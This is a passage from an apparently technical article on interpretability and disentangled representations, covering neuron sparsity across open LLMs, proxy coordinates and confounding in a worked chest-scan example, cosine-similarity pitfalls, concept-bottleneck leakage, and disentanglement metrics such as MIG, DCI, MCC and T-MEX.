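Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the increase in its loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold. The other families of dense models, which have no router, showed the same pattern, but less steeply.

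| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These numbers weaken the claim that large models are easy to study neuron by neuron. They are little evidence about whether each neuron has a single function, since a prediction could depend on 286,000 neurons that each have one. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

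inneratom-ai also found that much of the apparent selectivity of single neurons in two mixture-of-experts models came from the sorting of tokens before they reached the neurons. In such a model, a neuron's strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but the router has already grouped the tokens that the neuron receives. When inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on the identity of the token.

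The choice of text matters too, because a neuron that matches one concept on the texts examined can respond to something else on others. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, including random strings of words, system prompts, attempts to bypass safeguards, and invented patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. testingthewaters also suggests judging any neuron's description by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would.

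## What goes wrong when one coordinate stands in for one factor?

People who can't observe a factor directly often use a coordinate that seems to follow it as a proxy, and the usual justification is a high correlation. Suppose that a network trained on chest scans has a coordinate that its users have labelled "severity". In this made-up example, z1 is the severity of a lung disease and z2 is the patient's age. The two are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and the coordinate is the first one from the 30° rotation:

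p = 0.87 z1 + 0.50 z2.

p has a correlation of 0.87 with severity, so it would look reliable in a comparison with a few hundred expert ratings. But it also rises by half a unit with every standard deviation of age, which is enough to cause errors in several common uses.

### Attributing an outcome to the wrong factor

Suppose that hearing loss depends only on age, so that y = z2. A regression of y on p has the slope

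Cov(y, p) / Var(p) = 0.50 / 1 = 0.50.

Each unit of "severity" appears to add half a unit of hearing loss, although the disease has no effect on hearing. Adding more patients makes this false estimate more precise but does not correct it.

If both factors affect the outcome, with y = b1 z1 + b2 z2, the slope is 0.87 b1 + 0.50 b2. A real effect of severity can therefore disappear or change sign. With b1 = 1 and b2 = −2, the slope is −0.13, so severity appears to lower the outcome when it actually raises it.

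### Selecting cases and comparing populations

Suppose a hospital can treat only the 10% of its patients with the highest p. The top 10% of a standard Gaussian distribution averages 1.75, so the selected patients average 0.87 × 1.75 ≈ 1.52 in severity and 0.50 × 1.75 ≈ 0.88 in age. Selecting on severity itself would have given averages of 1.75 and 0. Average severity is only slightly lower when the hospital selects on p, but the typical selected patient is older than about 81% of all patients. Any later comparison of treated and untreated patients will also compare older patients with younger ones.

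A second hospital has patients who are just as ill but one standard deviation older. Their average p is 0.5 higher, so with the first hospital's cutoff of 1.28, 22% of them are counted as severe instead of 10%. Someone who sees only p cannot tell this age difference from a real rise in severity of 0.58 standard deviations.

The correlation of 0.87 may not carry over either. If the standard deviation of age is three times as large in the second hospital, the variance of p is 0.75 + 0.25 × 9 = 3, and its correlation with severity drops to 0.87/√3 = 0.50, even though the network is the same.

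Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* that real measurement errors are often systematic in this way, not random. For example, the disaster losses that a county reports depend partly on its capacity to collect data. Averaging more reports from the same county doesn't remove this error, just as averaging over more elderly patients doesn't remove age from p.

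### Adjusting for a proxy

Proxies are also popular as controls. A confounder is a common cause of a treatment and an outcome, and it can make the treatment look effective when it isn't. Suppose that sicker patients receive a higher dose t and take longer to recover, y, while the dose itself has no effect on recovery:

t = z1 + e1 and y = z1 + e2,

where e1 and e2 are independent noise with variance 1. Regressing y on t gives a slope of 1/2 = 0.5, all of it due to severity.

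Adjusting for severity would mean comparing patients who are equally ill. Adjusting for p compares patients with the same p, and their severity still varies, with a variance of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Dose and recovery time still share this remaining variation, so the slope is

0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2.

p accounts for 75% of the variance in severity, but adjusting for it removes only 60% of the false effect. In a study of 10,000 patients, the remaining 0.2 would be about 20 standard errors from zero.

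The other coordinate is r2 = −0.50 z1 + 0.87 z2. Adjusting for both coordinates removes the false effect entirely, because severity equals 0.87 p − 0.50 r2, so patients who match on both are equally ill. Someone who has labelled r2 "age" might leave it out, since age affects neither dose nor recovery here.

| Adjusted for | Remaining variance of severity | False effect of the dose |
|---|---|---|
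| nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| p | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| p and r2 | 0 | 0 |

Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald (2026), in *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable*, confirm that adjusting for a proxy instead of the confounder generally gives a biased answer. In the linear Gaussian case, the bias is small if the proxy is close to the confounder or if the treatment's direct effect dominates the confounding. They also prove that a single proxy can be enough if one knows exactly how it arises from the confounder. In the example, this means subtracting age's contribution of 0.25 from the variance of p before adjusting. The remaining covariance between dose and recovery is then 1 − 0.75/0.75 = 0, whereas ordinary adjustment leaves 1 − 0.75/1 = 0.25. This correction requires that the error in the proxy have no other link to the treatment or outcome, so it would fail if doctors also considered age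 when choosing the dose.

The last row of the table suggests that, as a general rule, entanglement harms uses that depend on how information is divided among the coordinates, but not uses that depend only on what the coordinates contain together.

### Which measures survive a change of axes

Applying the rule requires knowing which changes of axes leave a given measure the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, sorts measures by the transformations they tolerate, such as rotations only or any invertible linear map. The same sorting works for measures computed from a single network:

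| Measure | Survives rotation | Survives any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a linear probe on all coordinates | yes | yes |
| Linear adjustment for all coordinates | yes | yes |
| Euclidean distance between two inputs | yes | no |
| Total variance | yes | no |
| Cosine similarity | yes | no |
| Variance of one coordinate | no | no |
| Correlation of one coordinate with a factor | no | no |
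| Importance of one coordinate for a prediction | no | no |

A linear probe is a weighted sum of coordinates, fitted to predict a factor from labelled examples. If the fit has no penalty on the weights, the probe can compensate for any invertible linear map of the coordinates, as the next layer in a linear network can. With a penalty on squared weights, it can compensate only for rotation. With a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, it cannot compensate even for rotation.

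Rotating the coordinates changes a probe's individual weights but not its predictions. A probe for z1 has weights (1, 0) on the true factors and (0.87, −0.50) on the rotated coordinates, so the second coordinate now gets a quarter of the credit in an importance score based on squared weights. Rotation also changes the variance of each coordinate. If z1 has variance 4 and z2 has variance 1, the rotated coordinates have variances of 3.25 and 1.75. The total is still 5, but the ratio between the two variances has fallen from 4 to less than 2.

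Methods for comparing two networks' representations differ in which transformations they allow. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that fitting a linear regression from one representation to the other allows any invertible linear map, while Procrustes analysis allows only a rotation. Allowing more transformations is not always better. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out that a measure unchanged by every invertible linear map ignores the scale of different directions, so it can't distinguish a match in the largest principal components from a match in the smallest. Such a measure is also useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are examples, because it gives the same result for any representation.

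The nonlinear swirls used in the impossibility theorem can change the scores of every measure in the table. A swirled representation still contains the factors, but recovering them may require a nonlinear probe.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, or their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Many people use it to judge whether two words, documents or products are alike. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) lists it as unchanged by rotation and by uniform rescaling. Rotating the embeddings can therefore mix factors across coordinates without affecting their cosine similarity, but rescaling a single coordinate can change it.

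Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that some models leave this rescaling arbitrary. They studied linear recommender systems, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the user's embedding and the item's. If two items have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine similarity is 0. Tripling the first coordinate of every item and dividing the first coordinate of every user by three leaves every prediction unchanged, but it moves the items to (3, 1) and (3, −1), where their similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Rescaling the second coordinate instead gives −0.8, so the same predictions are compatible with the items appearing alike, unrelated or nearly opposite.

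Whether training fixes the scale depends on how it discourages overfitting. Penalizing the product of the two embedding matrices leaves the scale of each coordinate arbitrary. In the extreme case of as many coordinates as items, one permitted rescaling makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. Penalizing the user and item embeddings separately makes the solution unique up to rotation, so the similarities are unique. But in earlier experiments, models trained with the penalty on the product predicted new data better. Steck and colleagues also caution that unique similarities may not be the most meaningful ones.

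They illustrated the problem with simulated data on 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Three reasonable rescalings of the same trained model gave very different patterns of similarity between items. The analysis covers only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, since different layers often have different penalties. Among other remedies, they suggest training on cosine similarity directly and computing similarities from the model's predictions instead of its embeddings.

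*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but attributes the problem to the training objective. If the embeddings must have length 1, rescaling single coordinates is no longer possible, and cosine distance is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance. This is compatible with Steck and colleagues' first remedy. But normalising the embeddings of an ordinary dot-product model after training doesn't help, because cosine similarity already divides by the lengths, so the 0.8 in the example would not change.

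Even when the similarity is sound, how it divides among the coordinates depends on the choice of axes. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) interprets cosine similarity as a sum of contributions, one per ICA axis, each showing a meaning that two words share. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6, all from the first axis. After the 30° rotation, the contributions are 0.80 and −0.20. The sum is still 0.6, so explaining the similarity by its contributions requires a good reason for choosing those axes.

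### Unfair predictions from independent factors

In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) tested how entangled representations affect decisions, using the 12,600 unsupervised networks from the large comparison of VAE methods. For every pair of factors, they treated one as the target and the other as a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. They then trained boosted trees on 10,000 labelled examples to predict the target from the representation, without giving the trees the sensitive factor.

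Because the two factors were independent, a perfectly accurate prediction would also have been independent of the sensitive factor. The experimenters measured unfairness by how far the distribution of predictions moved, on average, when they fixed the sensitive factor at each of its values. On five of the seven datasets, unfairness reached 15–25% for some networks.

Locatello, Abbati and colleagues also proved that even the best possible predictor can be unfair in this sense. For example, suppose the target y and the sensitive factor s are two fair coin tosses, coded 0 or 1, and only their sum is available. A sum of 0 means that y is 0, a sum of 2 means that y is 1, and a sum of 1 means that y is equally likely to be either. A predictor that uses these probabilities predicts y = 1 in 25% of cases when s = 0 and in 75% of cases when s = 1, although the true rate is 50% in both groups.

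Networks with higher disentanglement scores generally gave fairer predictions. This held on all datasets for every score except modularity, and the DCI score had the strongest link to fairness. Part of the reason is that disentangled networks also tended to allow more accurate predictions. When Locatello, Abbati and colleagues compared each network with the five closest to it in accuracy, the link weakened but mostly remained, with exceptions on SmallNORB and Shapes3D.

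They caution that the correlations depend on which networks they included. The choice of predictor may matter too, since boosted trees benefit from aligned axes more than a linear probe would. Still, accuracy was a usable guide to fairness when nobody had recorded the sensitive factor. Among classifiers trained on different representations, the most accurate was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time.

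Dependence between the factors makes the problem worse. In experiments by Träuble and colleagues, unfairness rose with the correlation between the target and the sensitive factor. Training on matched pairs sharply reduced unfairness at every strength of correlation, occasionally to zero.

Recent work on chest X-rays shows that setting aside part of a representation for one factor isn't enough. In *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Sun, Li and Sun (2026) trained one encoder with separate outputs for disease and demographics (age, sex and ethnicity). They tested it on 34,809 images using the equalized-odds gap, which measures how much error rates differ between demographic groups.

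| Training method | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.4% |
| Separate outputs only | 16.7% |
| Separate outputs, with a penalty on dependence between them | 14.3% |
| Full method, which also aligns similar cases across groups | 10.9% |

Separate outputs alone did slightly worse than ordinary training, but the full method cut the gap by almost a third with little loss of diagnostic performance. A small network could still predict the patient's sex from the "disease" output with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 86.2% after ordinary training. The predictions therefore became fairer even though the representation still contained demographic information.

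Another approach removes a factor from the representation as a whole. In the lung example, deleting the coordinate labelled "age" leaves p, which still has a correlation of 0.50 with age. Erasing the direction that carries age leaves 0.87 p − 0.50 r2, which is severity alone. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) applied this kind of erasure to X-ray embeddings, removing what a linear classifier could use to predict sex, race and age. The erasure reduced the differences between age groups in how often a classifier labelled sick patients healthy. It is guaranteed to work only against linear classifiers, so a nonlinear one might still predict these attributes from what remains.

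### Concept scores that carry extra information

Labels can tie each coordinate to a chosen factor, but the coordinate may still encode other factors. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a score for each of several named concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then uses only those scores to predict a label, such as the species. A person can inspect the scores and correct wrong ones. Researchers often train both steps together, minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error.

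A score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose wing colour gives no information about which of two species a bird belongs to. Training could still produce scores of 0.9 for black-winged birds of the first species and 0.8 for those of the second, with 0.2 and 0.1 for the pale-winged birds of each. With a cutoff of 0.5, every concept prediction is correct, but the exact score identifies the species. Researchers call this leakage.

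Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it by comparing the score ĉ with the true concept c. Their concepts-task leakage is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where I is mutual information, y is the label and H(y) is the label's entropy. In the bird example, I(c; y) is 0 and I(ĉ; y) equals H(y), so the CTL has its maximum value of 1. Interconcept leakage (ICL) similarly compares what two scores reveal about each other with what the true concepts reveal.

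Ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal the problem at all. Parisini and colleagues picked pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy and replaced all their concept scores with the true values. They then measured how far each model's accuracy fell below that of a final predictor trained on the true concepts.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy of the two models | Label accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
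|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table of numbers | 0.993, 0.995 | 0.990, 0.991 | 0.000, 0.301 |
| dSprites | 0.993, 0.992 | 0.965, 0.965 | 0.000, 0.139 |
| Shapes3D | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.000, 0.674 |

Both Shapes3D models seemed perfect, but giving the second one the correct concepts lowered its performance by 67 percentage points, because its final predictor relied on the extra information in the scores. The two leakage measures distinguished the models in all three pairs.

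Leakage increased when training put little weight on the concepts, when the scores could hold much more detail than the concepts needed, and when the final predictor was too simple for the task. Removing some of the concepts the task required also increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the name helps it predict that a person is male. The paper tests for such leakage by starting with the concepts least correlated with the label. If the model's scores for those concepts predict the label better than the concepts' true values do, the scores must contain other information.

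*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both leakage measures for four recent designs, with one training run each:

| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| CBM (one number per concept) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM (a vector per concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM (a probabilistic version) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The first three CTL values mean that an average concept score carries extra information about the label equal to roughly 5–11% of the label's entropy. The ECBM's near-zero values are less impressive than they look, because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its cleaner concept scores don't explain its predictions.

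Concept directions fitted after training can be entangled too. A concept activation vector is a direction inside a network that points from examples without a concept to examples with it. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) notes that researchers usually fit each vector separately, so correlations in the data can make the vectors overlap. In the fruit example from the opening section, with shape and colour coded as ±1, the average banana differs from the average strawberry by 2 in shape and by 1.6 in colour. A "banana" vector drawn from the average strawberry to the average banana is therefore also largely a "yellow" vector. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) points out that a test of a model's sensitivity to one entangled concept will include its sensitivity to the other without the researcher knowing. This is the same attribution error as in the hearing-loss example.

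*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage must often make a model inaccurate, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model without leakage can hardly recognise reptiles, for instance, if nobody has labelled scales. On a bird dataset with only 22 labelled concepts, a model with 500 additional unlabelled coordinates identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. The two models' concept scores were about equally accurate, and on average 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were the same in both. These results required training the model with a penalty for errors it made when given the true concepts. Without that penalty, models of this kind could become almost unresponsive to corrections.

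This result can be reconciled with the case against leakage because the extra information in that model has its own coordinates. Using it therefore resembles adjusting for p and r2 together. Under Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, leakage is benign only if the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects a concept can be separated from the rest. Scores like those in the bird example, where one number carries both wing colour and species, do not meet this condition.

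Espinosa Zarlenga uses as evidence, in part, how much correcting a model's concepts improves its predictions, but Parisini and colleagues found that models trained with such corrections can learn to do well on this test by leaking information about the label. In some of their CEMs, the vector selected by the correct concept value carried more information about the label than the vector selected by the incorrect value. Correcting the concept then improves the prediction partly by revealing the label, so the improvement does not guarantee that a concept score measures only its concept.

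## How can a coordinate be tested as a measure of one factor?

The coordinate p from the lung example has a correlation of 0.87 with severity, but p also depends on age, which this correlation doesn't show. A test must therefore compare the coordinate with the other factors as well. Anyone who knows the true factor values for a sample of inputs can choose from several standard scores that compare every coordinate with every factor. These scores penalize a 30° rotation by different amounts, and most of them are misleading when the factors are correlated, so some researchers use conditional tests instead.

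### What each score rewards

Most of the scores are calculated in two steps, as Locatello and colleagues describe. The first step builds a table relating each coordinate to each factor. The second summarises the table in one number, usually by comparing the largest entry in a row or column with the others.

- **Mutual information gap (MIG).** For each factor, take the two coordinates with the most mutual information about it. Subtract the smaller value from the larger, divide by the factor's entropy, and average over the factors.
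- **SAP (separated attribute predictability).** This makes the same comparison using how well each coordinate predicts the factor on its own.
- **Modularity.** For each coordinate, divide its mutual information with every other factor by its mutual information with its best factor. Square these ratios, average them, and subtract the result from 1.
- **DCI.** Train a model to predict each factor from all the coordinates, and record how much each coordinate contributes. The disentanglement score is high if each coordinate matters for only one factor. The completeness score is high if each factor needs only one coordinate, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.
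- **Mean correlation coefficient (MCC).** Pair each factor with a different coordinate so that the absolute correlations are as high as possible overall, and average them.
- **R².** Fit a regression from all the coordinates to a factor, and report the share of the factor's variance that it explains.

MIG, SAP and DCI completeness measure compactness (one coordinate per factor), while modularity and DCI disentanglement measure whether each coordinate captures only one factor. R² from a regression on all the coordinates measures neither, because it depends only on whether they contain information about the factor in a form the regression can use.

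Two independent Gaussian factors, rotated by an angle θ, show how far the scores can diverge. Two Gaussian variables with correlation c share −½ ln(1 − c²) nats of mutual information, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The correlation of z1 is cos θ with the first coordinate and −sin θ with the second, which gives

I(r1; z1) = −ln sin θ and I(r2; z1) = −ln cos θ.

At 30° these are 0.69 and 0.14 nats, a gap of 0.55. At 45° both are 0.35 and the gap is zero, although the two coordinates together still determine z1 exactly. The table gives the scores for the same example, along with the FactorVAE score described earlier.

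| Score | 0° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², all coordinates | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FactorVAE score | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Modularity | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| SAP | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| MIG | 1 | about 0.2 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |

(The MIG row assumes that each variable is sorted into 20 equally full bins, since the mutual information between a continuous factor and an exact copy is infinite. The DCI row uses squared regression weights as the measure of importance, and the more usual boosted trees would give somewhat different values.)

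At 30°, a quarter of each coordinate's variance comes from the wrong factor, and the scores range from 0.19 to 1. The FactorVAE score is perfect because it depends only on which coordinate varies least when one factor is fixed, and fixing z1 still reduces the variance of r1 more than that of r2. Modularity is nearly perfect because it squares the ratio 0.14/0.69, which gives only 0.04. This may help explain why the retrained β-TCVAE did so much better on the FactorVAE score than on DCI.

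Different scores can therefore rank the same models differently. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), DIP-VAE-II had the best DCI score (0.867) and FactorVAE score (0.996) on Shapes3D but a MIG of only 0.089, while the β-VAE had the best MIG and SAP. A network that stored position in two separate coordinates would show the same pattern. Its DCI disentanglement would be high because each coordinate follows position alone, but its MIG would be low because both coordinates are equally informative about position.

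A low score can also mean that the network separated the factors along directions other than its axes. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025), in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, use labels to find those directions. They encode a batch of images that share one factor value, use PCA to find the direction of least variance, and combine the results from many batches. They then compute MIG along these directions. On Shapes3D, the MIG of an autoencoder called AVAE rose from 0.08 to 0.67, while the β-TCVAE's rose only from 0.40 to 0.46. The AVAE would thus be the better choice for someone with enough labels to find its directions, but not for someone who has to read single coordinates.

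### How correlated factors inflate the scores

Suppose that a coordinate is an equal mix of two standardised factors, r = z1 + z2, and that the factors have correlation ρ. The covariance of r with z1 is 1 + ρ and the variance of r is 2 + 2ρ, so its correlation with either factor is

(1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2).

| Correlation between the factors | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
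| Correlation of the mix with each factor | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.998 |

The coordinate is equally entangled in every column. At ρ = 0.9, most people would accept it as a measure of z1, although the evidence that it measures z2 is equally strong.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, use mixes of this kind to criticise MCC. In their example, one coordinate follows z1, and two others are the mixtures a·z2 + b·z3 and c·z2 + d·z3, with no weight equal to zero. They state that MCC then has its highest value, 1. That is true only in the limit. For the first mixture, the squared correlation with z2 falls short of 1 by

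b²(1 − ρ²) / (a² + b² + 2abρ),

where ρ is now the correlation between z2 and z3. This is above zero unless ρ is 1 or −1, and in those cases the two factors are copies of each other and there is nothing left to separate. With equal weights and ρ = 0.9, MCC is (1 + 0.97 + 0.97)/3 ≈ 0.98. The criticism survives the correction, since few readers would suspect a serious problem behind a score of 0.98.

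In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) work through the same example and find that MCC approaches 1 only as the correlation becomes extreme. For some other mixes, correlation between the factors lowers MCC. In the foot-length example, one coordinate was the sum of the factors and the other was their difference. At ρ = 0.8, the sum has a correlation of 0.95 with each factor but the difference has one of only 0.32, so MCC is 0.63, compared with 0.71 for independent factors. MCC therefore detects this kind of entanglement, which a penalty on dependence tends to produce, but it can miss entanglement when both coordinates are weighted towards the sum.

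Joshi and colleagues surveyed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning (which looks for factors that may cause one another). MCC was the most common score, used in 25 papers, followed by R² in nine and DCI in two. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) still uses MCC for dependent factors, and notes that several recent implementations square the correlations. Squaring turns 0.71 into 0.50 and 0.97 into 0.95, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

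R² between single coordinates and factors has a related weakness. If the factors z1 and z2 have correlation ρ = 0.9, a coordinate that copies z1 perfectly also explains 81% of the variance of z2, so a high R² with a second factor is not evidence of entanglement. A high R² with the intended factor doesn't rule out entanglement.

DCI tends to err in the other direction. In simulations by Joshi and colleagues, its disentanglement score fell close to zero for mixed coordinates that had kept all the information. It can also penalise coordinates that each follow one factor. Almudévar and Ortega simulated three such coordinates. The disentanglement score was 0.99 when the third factor was independent of the other two, but fell to 0.10 when that factor was their average, although the link between each coordinate and its factor was unchanged. A model that predicts one factor can then use several coordinates,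 and DCI treats this as mixing.

### Lost factors, extra coordinates and chance

Joshi and colleagues built their test representations from formulas instead of training networks, so any misleading score had to come from the metric itself. They found three further problems unrelated to correlation.

A representation can lose most of the factors and still score perfectly on MCC and DCI disentanglement. When the simulated encoder kept only one of ten independent factors, MCC was 1 because it averages only over the coordinates and factors that can be paired. DCI disentanglement was also perfect because it weights coordinates by their importance, and no coordinate is important for predicting a missing factor. R², averaged over all ten factors, fell to about 0.1.

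Extra coordinates also distort the scores. The DCI disentanglement of a thoroughly mixed representation rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates rose from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. MCC can instead be too low, because it matches each factor with only one coordinate. For example, if an encoder stores an angle as a sine and a cosine, MCC matches the angle with only one of the two.

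With few labelled examples, some coordinates will match a factor by luck. If m coordinates are unrelated to a factor, the largest correlation in a sample of n examples is typically about √(2 ln m / n), which is 0.29 for a layer of 4,096 coordinates and 200 examples. In small simulations, the MCC of pure noise was well above what the formula implies. Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring a random encoder of the same size on the same number of examples to show how much of a score could be luck. R² on held-out examples stayed near zero for random encoders, but it doesn't distinguish a rotated representation from one in which each coordinate matches a single factor.

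### A score for dependent factors

In the fruit example, a perfect shape coordinate carries 1 bit of information about shape. Because 90% of bananas are yellow and 90% of strawberries are red, it also carries 0.53 bits about colour. MIG for shape is therefore 0.47, and the modularity of the coordinate is 1 − 0.53² = 0.72. Both scores fall below 1 because shape and colour are correlated in the fruit, not because of a fault in the encoder.

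The score that Almudévar and Ortega published in 2026 removes this penalty by conditioning. They define two properties of a coordinate r that is meant to represent a factor z in an image x:

- r is **minimal** if I(r; x | z) = 0. Once the factor is known, the image reveals nothing more about the coordinate.
- r is **sufficient** if I(z; x | r) = 0. Once the coordinate is known, the image reveals nothing more about the factor.

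They call a representation disentangled if each factor has a coordinate, or a group of coordinates, that is both minimal and sufficient. They prove that a minimal coordinate is unaffected by the other factors and by nuisances, such as shadows, once its own factor is known. A sufficient coordinate contains all the image's information about its factor, so the other coordinates add none.

A coordinate is minimal exactly when I(r; z) = I(r; x), so the ratio I(r; z)/I(r; x) measures how close it is to minimal. The shape coordinate has a ratio of 1, because all of its information concerns shape. A coordinate that detects yellow bananas carries 0.99 bits about the image, of which 0.76 concern shape, so its ratio is about 0.76. Because I(r; x) covers the whole image, the ratio is also affected by shadows or backgrounds that nobody has labelled.

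Almudévar and Ortega also describe how to estimate modularity with two regressions. One predicts the coordinate from its own factor, and the other predicts it from all the factors. If the predictions agree, the other factors add nothing to the prediction. In the simulation where the DCI score fell from 0.99 to 0.10, this estimate stayed at 0.999.

With the correction, coordinates that mix factors can score too high. When all three coordinates were mixtures, the estimate was 0.35 with independent factors but 0.80 when the third factor was the average of the other two. Part of that increase is justified, because a coordinate that mixes the first two factors equally is then a clean measure of the third. Whether to call that coordinate a mixture or a measure of one factor depends on whether the user counts the average as a factor, which cannot be determined from the data.

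### Representations as measurements

Yao and colleagues treat a learned coordinate as a measuring instrument that should respond only to the factor it measures, as a thermometer should respond only to temperature. Their measurement model lists the factors each coordinate is supposed to depend on. A coordinate that depends on only one factor exclusively measures that factor. The factors may still cause one another and so be strongly correlated.

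Whether an exclusive measurement is good enough depends on its use. Yao and colleagues call a measurement causally valid for a given calculation if substituting it for the true factor leaves the result unchanged. A coordinate that stores the cube of severity is valid for adjustment, because patients with the same cube have the same severity. But if a coordinate stores twice the true dose, the estimated effect per unit will be half the real one. Exclusive measurement is not always necessary, since p and r2 together are enough for adjustment.

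Their score, T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity), checks the list of supposed links against data:

1. For each coordinate and factor, write down whether the measurement model includes a link.
2. Test whether the coordinate is independent of that factor once all the other factors are known. If the test rejects independence, count a link.
3. T-MEX is the number of coordinate–factor pairs where the two answers differ, so 0 is the best score.

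In the lung example, p should have a link to severity but not to age. Among patients with the same severity, p still rises with age, so the test finds a second link and T-MEX is 1. A perfect foot-length coordinate passes even though its correlation with height is 0.8, because it is constant among people whose feet are equally long.

Conditional tests also show that the coin-toss encoder's "match" coordinate is related to both colour and position, which scores based on single pairs cannot detect. Among objects on the left, the coordinate determines the colour exactly, and among red objects it determines the position.

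Even a perfect coordinate will sometimes fail because of false positives. At the usual 5% level, testing two absent links gives up to 0.1 false positives on average, so a T-MEX slightly above 0 is no cause for concern. When many tests use the same sample, Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of tests.

### A simulated confounder

In their simulation, Yao and colleagues set out to estimate the effect of one observed variable on another, confounded by a hidden factor, z1. An invertible network mixed z1 with two other hidden factors, z2 and z3. The researchers compared three versions of a coordinate meant to measure z1. Model A's coordinate came from a fully trained network, model B's came from a network trained for only 51 steps, and model C's was A's coordinate plus 0.2·z2 − 0.1·z3. The table shows averages over 50 datasets of 4,096 observations each.

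| Model | T-MEX | R² with z1 | R² with z2 | R² with z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B, barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| C, contaminated | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Model A's score is close to the 0.1 that chance alone would produce. Model C failed both tests in all 50 datasets, although its R² with z1 was 0.94 and its R² with the two contaminating factors was lower than model A's. Someone comparing R² values across factors might have judged C the cleaner coordinate. Yao and colleagues report that T-MEX rose with the error in the estimated effect, while R² had no clear relation to it.

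But T-MEX counts links without measuring their size. A coordinate equal to z1 + 0.001·z2 could fail as badly as one with a large contribution from z2, because only z2 changes it once z1 is fixed. Model C scores worse than Model B even though it is far closer to its target. To judge how much harm a link does, a user also needs to estimate its strength, for example by measuring the change in the coordinate per unit of the unwanted factor.

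### Grooming ants

The other experiment used real videos from ISTAnt, a benchmark with 44 recordings of ants in groups of three. The experimenters had exposed randomly chosen groups to a pathogen to test whether this changed how often the ants groomed one another. People had labelled only some of the videos, so a classifier had to label the rest.

High accuracy is not enough for this purpose. Suppose ants in both groups groom in 20% of frames, and a classifier makes no errors on unexposed ants but wrongly reports grooming in 10% of the frames of exposed ants. Its accuracy is 95% if the groups are equal in size, but it creates a false effect of 10 percentage points.

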